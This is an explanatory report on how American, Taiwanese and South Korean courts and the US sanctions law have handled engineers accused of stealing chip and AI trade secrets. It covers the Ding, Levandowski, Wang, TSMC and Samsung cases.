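Even a very high valuation does not guarantee a long sentence, since a design's value to its owner is not the same as the harm from a copy that no competitor has used. Biswamohan Pani downloaded Intel documents in 2008, around the time he moved to its rival AMD. Intel valued them at $200 million to $400 million. If the judge had used that as the loss, the sentencing guidelines would have suggested 10 years or more. Pani pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 and received three years.

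### Cooperation and Zhang's 120 days

Another factor in Xiaolang Zhang's sentence was a government motion to lower his offence level by two, which Judge Davila granted, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024). Prosecutors can file this kind of motion only if a defendant has substantially helped investigate or prosecute someone else. It is unclear who that was in Zhang's case.

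A two-level reduction usually takes only a few months off a range of this size. Davila also granted a variance, which may well have shortened the term more. He imposed no fine and recommended a minimum-security camp near San Jose, where Zhang's family lived. Zhang had more than four months after the hearing to report to prison.

The forfeiture order suggests that Zhang had confidential documents from companies other than Apple. Besides Apple documents, he gave up several sets of confidential papers and notebooks from Marvell, an American chip company, and some documents belonging to Marvell and TSMC. The single charge against him concerned only Apple's circuit board. The order does not show that he stole the other papers, which he may have kept from an earlier job.

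### One day short of a year

Ding's term of 12 months less a day may keep him in prison longer than a term of a year and a day would. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days a year off for good conduct, but only if their sentence is longer than a year. Somebody sentenced to a year and a day could therefore leave after about 312 days. Ding would not qualify for the credit, so he could serve about seven weeks more.

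The more likely benefit is to Ding's immigration status, as Reuters noted that he is a Chinese national. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a prison term of at least one year is an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. An offence with a sentence one day shorter does not count as one. Defence lawyers often ask for such a sentence for this reason, but it is not clear that Chhabria had this in mind. Ding could also still be deportable on other grounds.

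### Fines and restitution

Miller gave Ding's fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave it as $25,000. One of them presumably added or dropped a zero. The lower figure seems a little more likely, because Miller followed the case for months while Business Today relied partly on a Reuters report, but only the written judgment can confirm it.

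The restitution, just under $190,000, was much larger than either figure. Restitution covers a victim's actual losses, and a company that still has its files may have trouble proving any loss beyond the time its staff and lawyers spent on the case. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited recovery of those expenses, ruling that a convicted defendant must reimburse a victim for taking part in the government's investigation and the court proceedings, but not for a private investigation that the victim started for its own purposes.

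This helps to explain why restitution has so little to do with the seriousness of the theft. Gong received the longest prison term in the table but owes the least of the five defendants with known amounts. An employer that wants compensation for a stolen secret has to sue. Levandowski owed the most restitution, $756,499, but that was less than half of one per cent of the $179 million that the arbitrators had already awarded to Google.

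### The pardon

President Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski on 20 January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term. Levandowski had not begun his sentence because Alsup had allowed a delay, so he served no prison time for the theft. The White House listed several supporters of the pardon from the technology industry, including the investor Peter Thiel, and cited Alsup's praise of Levandowski as a brilliant engineer.

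A pardon forgives a federal crime but is not a finding of innocence, and this one did not cancel Google's civil award. Because of it, the defendant in what Alsup considered the biggest trade secret crime he had seen served less time than Zhang, a hardware engineer with no company of his own. Few defendants have such well-connected friends, so few could hope for the same result.

### Waiting for trial

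For most of these engineers, the case lasted far longer than the sentence. Ding's indictment was unsealed in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024), two and a half years before his sentencing. While a case is pending, a defendant may find it almost impossible to get another job in the industry, and has to keep paying lawyers or rely on court-appointed ones.

Many defendants remain free while their cases are pending. Bloomberg Government reported that Ding stayed free after the jury convicted him because the judge did not consider him likely to flee. Ding had once booked a one-way flight to Beijing, but he did appear for sentencing.

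By contrast, a court ordered Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, to stay in custody after prosecutors pointed to his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. If he remains there until his trial in January, he will have spent about three months in jail, not much less than Zhang's whole sentence. That time would count towards his sentence if the jury convicts him.

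### National figures

Nearly all federal convictions come from guilty pleas. According to the Sentencing Commission, about 97% of the roughly 64,000 people sentenced in the 2022 fiscal year had pleaded guilty. That figure leaves out people who were acquitted or whose cases were dismissed, because the Commission collects data only on people who reach sentencing.

The federal courts' own statistics for the same year cover all defendants whose cases ended.

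| Outcome, fiscal 2022 | Share of 71,954 defendants |
|---|---|
| Pleaded guilty | 89.5% |
| Convicted at trial | 1.9% |
| Case dismissed | 8.2% |
| Acquitted at trial | 0.4% |

The overall conviction rate was therefore about 91%, in line with the 90%-plus rates the Justice Department usually reports. Among the 1,669 defendants who went to trial, 83% were convicted. Because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and settle most of them, these rates are weak evidence of how a jury would decide a disputed trade secret charge.

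There is no equally good national figure for trade secret theft, because the Commission's annual tables group it with fraud, embezzlement and other theft, which come under the same guideline and number in the thousands each year. The average sentence for the group is roughly two years, and six of the seven known terms in the table of engineers are shorter. But that average is a poor benchmark for an engineer who copied files and never used them, because the group includes large frauds with real losses and many defendants with criminal records.

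### Conviction rates with fugitives and pending cases

The six main American cases have eight defendants. Prosecutors have convicted every defendant whose case has finished, but the conviction rate falls quickly as those with unfinished cases are counted.

| Defendants counted | Convicted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that have finished | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Plus Wang, who is in China | 3 | 4 | 75% |
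| Plus Chen, the Ghandalis and Khosravi, whose cases are pending | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |

If the three convictions survive, the final conviction rate will be at least 37.5%, because the pending cases could still end in convictions. It will rise to 87.5% if prosecutors also convict all four remaining defendants. Wang's case is different because it could stay open indefinitely without ever counting as a loss in the official statistics.

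Absent defendants can change the conviction rate even more within a single case. Prosecutors charged six people in the Skyworks and Avago case, but only Hao Zhang was within reach of arrest. He was convicted, so the rate is 17% if it counts everyone charged and 100% if it counts only defendants within reach.

Counting defendants also hides partial defeats. The Justice Department would record Ding, Levandowski and Xiaolang Zhang simply as convicted, but prosecutors charged them with 48 counts in total, and nine of those have ended in convictions that still stand. Most of the others were dropped in Levandowski's plea deal, which was a success for the government, but losing Ding's seven espionage counts was a defeat.

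## Defendants out of reach and the use of sanctions

Weibao Wang's case has not advanced since a grand jury indicted him in April 2023, because he is in China. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and one might not help much, since Chinese law forbids the government to hand over its own citizens. Prosecutors also can't try him in his absence. The federal rules require a defendant to be in court when the trial begins, and in 1993 the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for a defendant who had fled before trial. A company, however, can appear through its lawyers, so Pangang and Fujian Jinhua, both state-owned, stood trial in California.

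An indictment limits where an absent defendant can travel, because it normally comes with an arrest warrant and more than 100 countries have extradition treaties with the United States. Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, and extradited him in 2018. Agents arrested Hao Zhang, the Tianjin professor later convicted of economic espionage, when he flew into Los Angeles in May 2015. He probably did not know about the charges, because prosecutors had kept the indictment sealed.

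When the government publishes an indictment, it loses the chance to arrest a suspect who doesn't know about the charges. In return, it can accuse the suspect publicly and warn potential employers. Wang's case was one of five chosen to launch the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint project of the Justice and Commerce Departments, according to Foley & Lardner's *USA v. Wang*, so it had some use as publicity even though no trial was expected. Public charges are hard on a defendant abroad who is innocent, because he can clear his name only by doing what Wang would have to do, which is come back and risk prison.

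### The day Wang left

Wang was present when agents searched his home in late June 2018, and he told them he had no plans to travel. Within hours he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou, on a flight that left just before midnight the same day.

He could legally leave the country, as people who face no charges normally can. The agents had a warrant to search his home and seize his computers, but nobody had charged him with a crime. The computers they had just seized contained the best evidence against him, Apple's source code.

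Foley & Lardner wrote that Wang escaped "only hours before likely capture" and credited Apple's reviews of its access logs. The reviews did identify him, but it seems unlikely that he was within hours of capture. Agents would have needed time to examine the computers, and he was not indicted until almost five years later.

The timing of the indictment probably owes something to the five-year limit on bringing charges, since five of the six items that Wang allegedly took date from April 2018. The limit is suspended while a person is fleeing from justice, but Wang's lawyers could have disputed whether that applied to him before he was charged. The count for the source code, dated August 2016, seems to need this exception, unless prosecutors can rely on the fact that he still had the code in 2018.

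### Arrests before a flight

FBI agents also questioned Xiaolang Zhang in late June 2018, and he admitted taking Apple's files. On 7 July they learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day and was travelling alone. They arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security. Because his ticket was a round trip, it was less obvious that he was fleeing than it was with Wang, but his confession had already given the agents grounds to arrest him.

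Jizhong Chen also gave an innocent reason for his trip, saying he was going to China to visit his sick father. Prosecutors filed their complaint in time for agents to arrest him the day before his flight.

Ding's case began much like Wang's. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and did not arrest him. But Ding was still in California when they returned to arrest him in March.

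| Suspect | What agents had done | Trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibao Wang | Searched his home that day | One-way to China, June 2018 | Left; still in China |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Obtained his admission days earlier | Round trip to China, July 2018 | Arrested at the airport |
| Jizhong Chen | Prepared a sworn complaint | To China, January 2019 | Arrested the day before |
| Linwei Ding | Searched his home the day before | One-way to China, January 2024 | Stayed; arrested in March |

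An early search secures the files before the suspect can delete them, but the suspect also learns of the investigation, perhaps before agents have enough evidence for an arrest. If agents wait for that evidence, the files may be gone.

### How judges weigh flight

A federal judge must release a defendant before trial if some set of conditions would reasonably ensure that the person returns to court and does not endanger anyone. Engineers are seldom dangerous, so the argument is usually about whether they will flee. The judge considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's family, job, money and ties to the area. Common conditions include giving up a passport, putting up property as security and wearing a location monitor.

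Without an extradition treaty, misjudging whether a defendant will flee has serious consequences for the government. In December 2019, prosecutors told Judge Davila they were deeply concerned that Zhang and Chen would flee if the court stopped monitoring their location. Their concern was understandable after Wang's departure, but Zhang did not flee, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

A conviction reverses the burden of proof, so the judge must jail the defendant until sentencing unless there is clear and convincing evidence that the person is unlikely to flee. Ding had a company in Shanghai and had once booked a one-way trip to Beijing, which made him look like a flight risk, but Judge Chhabria let him stay free for the seven months until his sentencing.

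His record since the search was probably the best evidence of whether he would flee, because he had already had two years to do so. If the judge had relied on the old plane ticket, Ding would have spent those seven months in jail, more than half the sentence he eventually received. Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States either, which probably counts against releasing Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer in custody awaiting trial.

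### Luring a suspect back

Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian and German citizen living in Ningbo, China, came to the United States expecting to make a sale. He and Yilong Shao had worked for a Canadian manufacturer of battery assembly lines. An American electric-car company, identified in news reports as Tesla, bought the manufacturer in 2019. Pflugbeil and Shao then sold equipment based on the manufacturer's secrets through a business in China, which they advertised on Google, YouTube and LinkedIn.

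In September 2023, undercover agents went to a packaging trade show in Las Vegas and posed as buyers who wanted to make batteries on Long Island. They met Shao there and were later introduced to Pflugbeil by email. That November, Pflugbeil sent one of the agents a 66-page proposal for an assembly line costing more than $15 million that included at least half a dozen of the victim's drawings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of China Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. Agents arrested Pflugbeil in March 2024, when he travelled to New York to negotiate.

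Pflugbeil pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 24 months in prison in December 2024. The prosecutor, Breon Peace, said Pflugbeil had thought, "incorrectly, that he was outside the reach of U.S. prosecutors", and promised to protect American innovation "no matter where you try to hide". Shao was still at large when Pflugbeil was sentenced.

Shao had met the agents in person in Las Vegas fifteen months earlier. They presumably let him go because they did not yet have the proposal, and arresting him would have ended the operation before it reached Pflugbeil. The gamble was reasonable, but it left the founder of the business free. An operation like this also depends on the suspect wanting something in America. Wang, who already had a job elsewhere, may never give agents that chance.

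### The sanctions law

Sanctions do not require anybody to turn up. They are government orders that restrict dealings with a named person or company, and since 2023 the United States has had a set designed for trade secret theft. Under the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), the president must regularly report to Congress on foreign persons and companies that fall into any of these groups:

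- those that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
- those that gave significant support to such a theft, or provided goods or services to help it or to benefit significantly from it
- companies that they own or control, and anyone acting for them
- the chief executives and directors of companies in the first two groups

The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023 and must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. "Knowingly" includes cases where somebody should have known. The president must impose at least five of twelve possible measures on a company named under the law, such as freezing its assets, banning American investment in it or barring its executives from the country. An individual named under the law loses access to any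 American assets and cannot get a visa. The president can waive these sanctions in the national interest, and the law expires in January 2030.

Congress wanted the first report by July 2023, but the government did not use the law until 24 February 2026. It then listed Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sells software exploits to customers including the Russian government, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

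Peter Williams, an Australian insider at an American defence contractor, stole eight "zero-day" exploits, which attack software flaws that have no patch, between 2022 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Williams was within reach of prosecutors and received 87 months in prison, but his customer was in St Petersburg.

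The new law added little in that case. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the Treasury also listed Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and the affiliate on the same day under an older sanctions programme against cyberattacks, which was enough to freeze their assets.

### Zhisuan and its backer

On 19 October 2026, the State Department listed Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme where he had pitched. The four entities were MiraclePlus's management company, two of its funds, and a partnership wholly owned by one of the funds. The five were the first Chinese targets, and this time the department did not rely on an older sanctions programme.

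IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the department found Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus had supported the theft by giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The other three firms were listed because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five measures against the funds: an asset freeze, a cap on American bank loans, bans on foreign-exchange and banking transactions under US jurisdiction, and a ban on significant American investment. The government had imposed the same five on Operation Zero. The freeze has the most effect because it already prohibits nearly all dealings.

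The government did not list Ding, and could not have while he was in California, because the law counts anyone in the United States as a "United States person", whatever their nationality.

The dates are a problem for the State Department, as they were for Ding's prosecutors. Ding uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged secret documents in 2022, before the law existed, so the listing has to rest on what he took in 2023. Zhisuan was incorporated in October 2023, five months after he uploaded the last of the documents. It could have benefited from the theft, but it could hardly have taken part, unless his download that December counts as another theft.

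The department also had to find that the theft, which Chhabria had called feeble, posed a significant threat to the country. The two views can be consistent, since the legal test is likely harm and Google's designs might have been dangerous if someone more capable had used them. Still, the department's assessment is more alarming than the one the judge reached after hearing the evidence.

The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), so Chhabria's ruling may not be final. Most coverage of the case had not mentioned the appeal.

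### Did MiraclePlus invest?

MiraclePlus replied on 20 October that it had never invested in Zhisuan, that nobody had contacted it before the listing, and that it was trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to TMTPost's *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*.

The evidence that the investment took place is mixed. A pseudonymous commentary, Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), found that the Chinese company register has listed Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder since the company was founded. But the court file contains an investment agreement dated 20 November 2023, under which one of the listed funds would pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of the company. The two sides may have signed the agreement but never completed the deal. If so, the State Department's main reason for listing MiraclePlus is wrong, and the only remaining reason is that it gave Ding a stage.

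Even a completed investment would have come more than six months after the last upload of alleged secrets, which raises the commentary's question of how money can support a theft that is already over. The government could rely on the prosecutors' argument that Ding's crime was still going on, or argue that an investor who takes a stake is seeking to benefit. The second argument fits the law's purpose better, though the law's wording is clumsy enough to dispute.

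China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### What sanctions can reach

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that the usual tools often fail when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas. If prosecutors had indicted Zhisuan, it could have ignored them. Sanctions take effect without its cooperation, and they can extend to investors, subsidiaries and directors who never handled a stolen file.

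The effect of sanctions depends on how much the target needs dollars or dealings with Americans. Zhisuan probably had nothing in the United States to freeze. MiraclePlus has more to lose, although the listed funds invest in yuan and its dollar fund is not on the list. Huxiu expects the main damage to come from American investors and customers cautiously backing away from MiraclePlus or from the hundreds of start-ups in its portfolio. Chinese law also forbids companies in China to help enforce foreign sanctions that discriminate against Chinese firms.

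Trade restrictions can seriously harm a manufacturer. In October 2018 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to Fujian Jinhua, which relied on American chipmaking equipment, and the company's plans to mass-produce memory chips stalled. Its acquittal more than five years later did not end the restrictions.

The 2023 law does not allow sanctions on Wang or his later employer over Apple's files, because the alleged thefts happened in 2016 and 2018. Shao's business might be a better candidate for sanctions, since Pflugbeil sent the victim's drawings to the undercover agent in November 2023.

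### Safeguards

A jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Ding stole trade secrets, but nobody had to prove anything about MiraclePlus in court. The law provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and it does not define "significant". It also omits "knowingly" from the category covering supporters, so an investor who did not know that a founder's technology was stolen could still qualify for sanctions.

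A target warned of sanctions could move its money before the freeze, which is a good reason not to warn it but does not explain the lack of a hearing afterwards. Seed investors put small sums into many young companies and rarely inspect the code. MiraclePlus offered Ding money, coaching and a chance to pitch, which is roughly what it offers everyone. If that is enough to justify sanctions, any start-up programme that admits a former Google engineer is taking a risk it cannot easily check.

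A listed company can ask the government to reconsider, and it may be able to sue under general administrative law. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge in 2021 to block a Pentagon listing that would have barred Americans from investing in it. But that case arose under a different law, and courts usually defer to the government on national security.

Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their business with MiraclePlus and the three related entities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The Treasury gave no grace period for Zhisuan.

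## Heavier sentences in Taiwan and South Korea

Within six days in April 2026, courts in South Korea and Taiwan sentenced three former employees of Samsung and TSMC to seven years, six years and four months, and ten years in prison. An appeals court has since cut the seven-year term to five, but all three terms are still longer than the longest of the eight American ones, which was 46 months.

### Photographing TSMC's screens

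Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC, where he worked to increase the share of working chips the factory produced. He left for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a subsidiary of a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Tokyo Electron wanted to supply the etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon wafers, for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. A supplier that knows exactly how its machines perform in the customer's factory can adjust them to win the order.

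Chen Li-ming got this information from former colleagues, according to the court's findings as the news site Domino Theory summarised them. In August 2023, Wu Ping-chun opened a file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's Hsinchu headquarters and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen did the same at the home of Ko Yi-ping, who had logged in remotely. Another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, began using an unsuspecting colleague's password in May 2024 and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files about the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.

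Fourteen angstroms is 1.4 nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) gave the figure as 14 nanometres, which would make the stolen technology more than a decade old.

### How TSMC noticed

TSMC appears to have detected the photography from how someone was reading the files. The company has not explained its methods, but *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a law-journal article, pieces them together from press reports. TSMC's systems record who opens which document, when, from where, on what device and for how long. Software then looks for odd patterns, such as a login from outside while the employee is in the building, or pages turned at perfectly regular intervals.

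According to those reports, Chen Li-ming photographed more than 400 images at home while he still worked for TSMC, keeping each login to about three minutes because longer ones would have set off an alarm. After leaving, he met former colleagues in a Starbucks near the Hsinchu science park. The steady pace of the page-turning triggered an alert, and the café's cameras showed him photographing the screen. Domino Theory's summary of the court's findings mentions only the meeting room and Ko's home, so the café story is less certain.

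TSMC filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, almost two years after the meeting with Wu. The monitoring was clever but slow, and it does not seem to have exposed Chen Wei-chieh, perhaps because the logs listed the colleague whose password he had borrowed.

Under Taiwanese law, a company is fined if an employee steals secrets in the course of work, unless the company did its best to prevent the theft. While checking whether Tokyo Electron Taiwan could use that defence, investigators found more TSMC material in its cloud storage, and Chen Li-ming identified Chen Wei-chieh as the source.

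### The judgment of 27 April 2026

The sentences reported below come from *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and most of the reasons for them come from *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026).

| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Sentence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 14 years | 10 years | Five offences; some credit for identifying Chen Wei-chieh |
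| Chen Wei-chieh | Unclear | 6 years | 14-angstrom files; only a partial admission; no forgiveness from TSMC |
| Wu Ping-chun | 9 years | 3 years | Confessed; TSMC forgave him in writing |
| Ko Yi-ping | 7 years | 2 years | Confessed, helped to establish the facts; TSMC forgave him in writing |
| Lu Yi-yin, of Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Unclear | 10 months, suspended | Deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs, then reported it |
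| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$145 million in two indictments | NT$150 million fine, suspended | Poor supervision, but cooperated and settled with TSMC |

The court suspended Tokyo Electron Taiwan's fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. These payments add up to the full fine, about $4.8 million, so the suspension mainly redirects two-thirds of the money to TSMC. Prosecutors had found no evidence that the company itself took part in the theft, but its parent replaced the subsidiary's chairman, president and vice-president before the verdict.

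TSMC's forgiveness made a large difference to sentencing. Wu and Chen Wei-chieh were both TSMC employees who supplied files to the same person, but Wu's term was half as long, partly because Chen Wei-chieh took more advanced technology and refused to admit the security offence. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026) records that he had also changed his phone and scrapped his work laptop after hearing about the investigation. In that ruling, a month before the verdict, the judges kept both Chens in custody and rejected electronic monitoring. Ding, by contrast, stayed free even after a jury convicted him.

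The two Chens appealed, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Wu and Ko did not appeal, and Lu's appeal was still pending. A ten-year sentence became final less than 13 months after TSMC's complaint, less than half the time between Ding's indictment and his sentencing.

### Taiwan's four offences

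Taiwan's two laws against stealing trade secrets, the Trade Secrets Act and the National Security Act, create four levels of offence. "Abroad" in the table includes mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

| Offence | Law | Prison term | Victim must file a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a trade secret | Trade Secrets Act, art. 13-1 | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Taking one for use abroad | Trade Secrets Act, art. 13-2 | 1–10 years | No |
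| Taking a core-technology secret for use abroad | National Security Act, art. 8(2) | 3–10 years | No |
| Taking a core-technology secret for a foreign state or a body it controls | National Security Act, art. 8(1) | 5–12 years | No |

Taiwan's government publishes a list of "national core key technologies", similar to South Korea's list of national core technologies. It includes methods for making sub-14-nanometre chips. The legislature passed the security offences in 2022, but they took effect only on 5 December 2023, when the government issued the first list. Chen met Wu that August, before the offences were in force, so the security convictions presumably rest on later sessions.

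Chen's offence was on the third level. He worked in Taiwan for a Taiwanese subsidiary, but its parent company is in Japan, which Domino Theory considered crucial. Prosecutors did not have to show that he meant to help the Japanese government. According to AP's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years*, the judge found that he mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance".

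The biggest legal difference is that the heavier charge in the United States depends on who benefits, while an engineer in Taiwan can face the three-year minimum because of what the technology is and where it is going. If American law had worked this way and had listed Google's chip designs, what Ding intended for the Chinese state would hardly have mattered, since he plainly meant to use the designs in Shanghai.

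The first level gives the victim some control. Another TSMC employee, Liao, also showed material to Chen, but prosecutors dropped the case because they found no intention to use it abroad and TSMC filed no complaint. 章 suspects that Liao had helped the investigation. Taiwanese companies have asked for the same control over the other three levels, which would let them offer minor participants a way to avoid prosecution in return for evidence against the organiser. The government has refused.

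Prosecutors have been investigating Lo Wei-jen, a TSMC senior vice-president who retired in July 2025 at 75 and joined Intel that October. He reportedly took dozens of boxes of his own notes. 章 argues that taking TSMC's secrets to Intel could count as espionage for a foreign state, the fourth level, because the US government owns about 10% of Intel. That seems a stretch, since the law refers to bodies that a foreign state set up or substantially controls, and a 10% shareholder rarely controls a company. TSMC has sued Lo, but the allegation that he leaked secrets remains unproven.

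### Twelve pages of Samsung's recipe

The South Korean case began in September 2016, when a Samsung engineer named Park, who had worked on the company's 18-nanometre DRAM process, allegedly copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages and took them to CXMT in the Chinese city of Hefei. Making a memory chip takes hundreds of steps, and a document called a process recipe plan sets out their order and the equipment and settings for each. The fullest account is 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which draws on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

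CXMT's finished plan had 615 steps. If Park's notes covered all of them, he fitted about 50 on each page, so he must have written very small or left out much of the detail. Security software can't detect a person writing in a notebook, whereas the hidden camera in the Nanya case gave off a wireless signal.

At Jeon's appeal, prosecutors said CXMT's own draft had 536 steps and grew to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, according to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026). The specialist may have been Park, although 채 describes his speciality differently. The order of the steps hardly changed after Park arrived. In 2018 CXMT placed a single order for 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) of equipment. Jeon testified that no company would risk this without a recipe it knew would work, and that he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's.

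As a precaution, CXMT executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and some Korean recruits officially joined a fertiliser company. Jeon confirmed that staff had instructions to assume Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four hearts on the messaging app WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from travelling.

Samsung's monitoring apparently uncovered none of this. In 2022, investigators were looking into a different leak, of technology for equipment that deposits thin layers on wafers, when they seized a server and found a presentation file containing photographs of Samsung's recipe. This was about six years after Park's notes, a far longer lag than in any of the American cases. Park reportedly complained that he had told people not to take photographs. He is now believed to be in China, and Interpol has issued a notice asking police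 to find him.

### Kim's three sentences and Jeon's two

The deposition case led investigators to Kim, a former Samsung manager who had become CXMT's first head of development. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reports that he leaked seven documents on deposition technology and received hundreds of millions of won (at least tens of thousands of dollars).

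| Date | Court's decision on Kim |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Seven years |
| July 2025 | Six years and a fine of 200 million won |
| February 2026 | Supreme Court orders a retrial |
| 23 April 2026 | Six years and four months, and the same fine |

The first appeals court cut Kim's sentence by a year because he had cooperated and had not taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology. The Supreme Court then objected to how the lower courts had counted his crimes. Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* explains that acquiring, using and disclosing a secret are separate offences in South Korea, even when accomplices pass the secret among themselves. The correction added only four months to Kim's term, but it also overturned partial acquittals of two other defendants. No further appeal by Kim has been prominently reported.

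Jeon's case grew out of the investigation of Kim. Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung, where he estimated the cost of equipping factories, and he did similar work at CXMT. Prosecutors said he received about 2.9 billion won (almost $2 million) over six years (Yang, 2026, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*). On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison, finding that he had conspired with others and knowingly used leaked technology. In his favour, the judges doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, a factor absent from the American sentences.

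Jeon had denied everything at his trial, but in September he confessed, apologised to Samsung and became a witness against his former colleagues. The Seoul High Court cut his term to five years on 22 October because he had not worked directly on development and was helping to establish the truth in other cases. Either side could appeal to the Supreme Court.

Jeon's change of story matters to the other defendants, most of whom say CXMT's Korean engineers built the recipe from their combined experience and memory. At his trial he said they could have done this, but on appeal he said it was impossible. He had an obvious reason to please the appeal judges. He also told them he had never worked on a process more advanced than 40 nanometres and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one, so he is a poor witness on what a process engineer can remember. Park's notes and the photographs on the server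 are much better evidence.

### South Korea's statute

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act works much like Taiwan's security law. Neither law requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The South Korean government designates certain technologies as national core technologies, and 18-nanometre DRAM was one. Since 2020 the Act has set a minimum of three years in prison for leaking such a technology for use abroad, while earlier versions set only a maximum. Press accounts are unclear about how the courts applied these versions to conduct that started in 2016 and went on for years.

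Prosecutors usually add charges under the country's unfair competition law, which covers ordinary trade secrets. The Supreme Court's ruling in Kim's case concerned that law.

### Explaining the longer terms

Differences in the law explain only part of the gap between sentences in Taiwan and South Korea and those in the United States. Chen's offence carries up to 10 years, the same as the American maximum for one count of theft, but it also has a three-year minimum, which American law lacks. Ko received less than three years only because Taiwanese law lets judges reduce a term for confession and cooperation.

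Ahn Seung-ho, a former Samsung vice-president, used the company's internal material in patent suits against it in the United States, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘삼성전자 기밀 유출’ 안승호 전 부사장 항소심도 실형* (2026). An SK Hynix employee leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese firms while looking for a job, according to Wang's *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (2026).

| Defendant | Seniority | Reported reward | Use of the material | Latest term |
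|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Engineer | Better results at work | By an equipment supplier | 10 years |
| Kim | Manager | Hundreds of millions of won | Chip production by a rival | 6 years 4 months |
| Jeon | Manager | About 2.9 billion won | Chip production by a rival | 5 years |
| Ahn Seung-ho | Vice-president | Unclear | Lawsuits against Samsung | 3 years |
| SK Hynix employee | Unclear | Hoped for a job | Unclear | 18 months |

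Sentences did not rise with seniority or pay. The vice-president received a shorter sentence than the managers, and Jeon was apparently paid far more than Kim but also received a shorter sentence. High pay may still have helped prove that the Koreans knew what they were doing. Prosecutors say members of CXMT's second development team earned three to five times their Samsung salaries.

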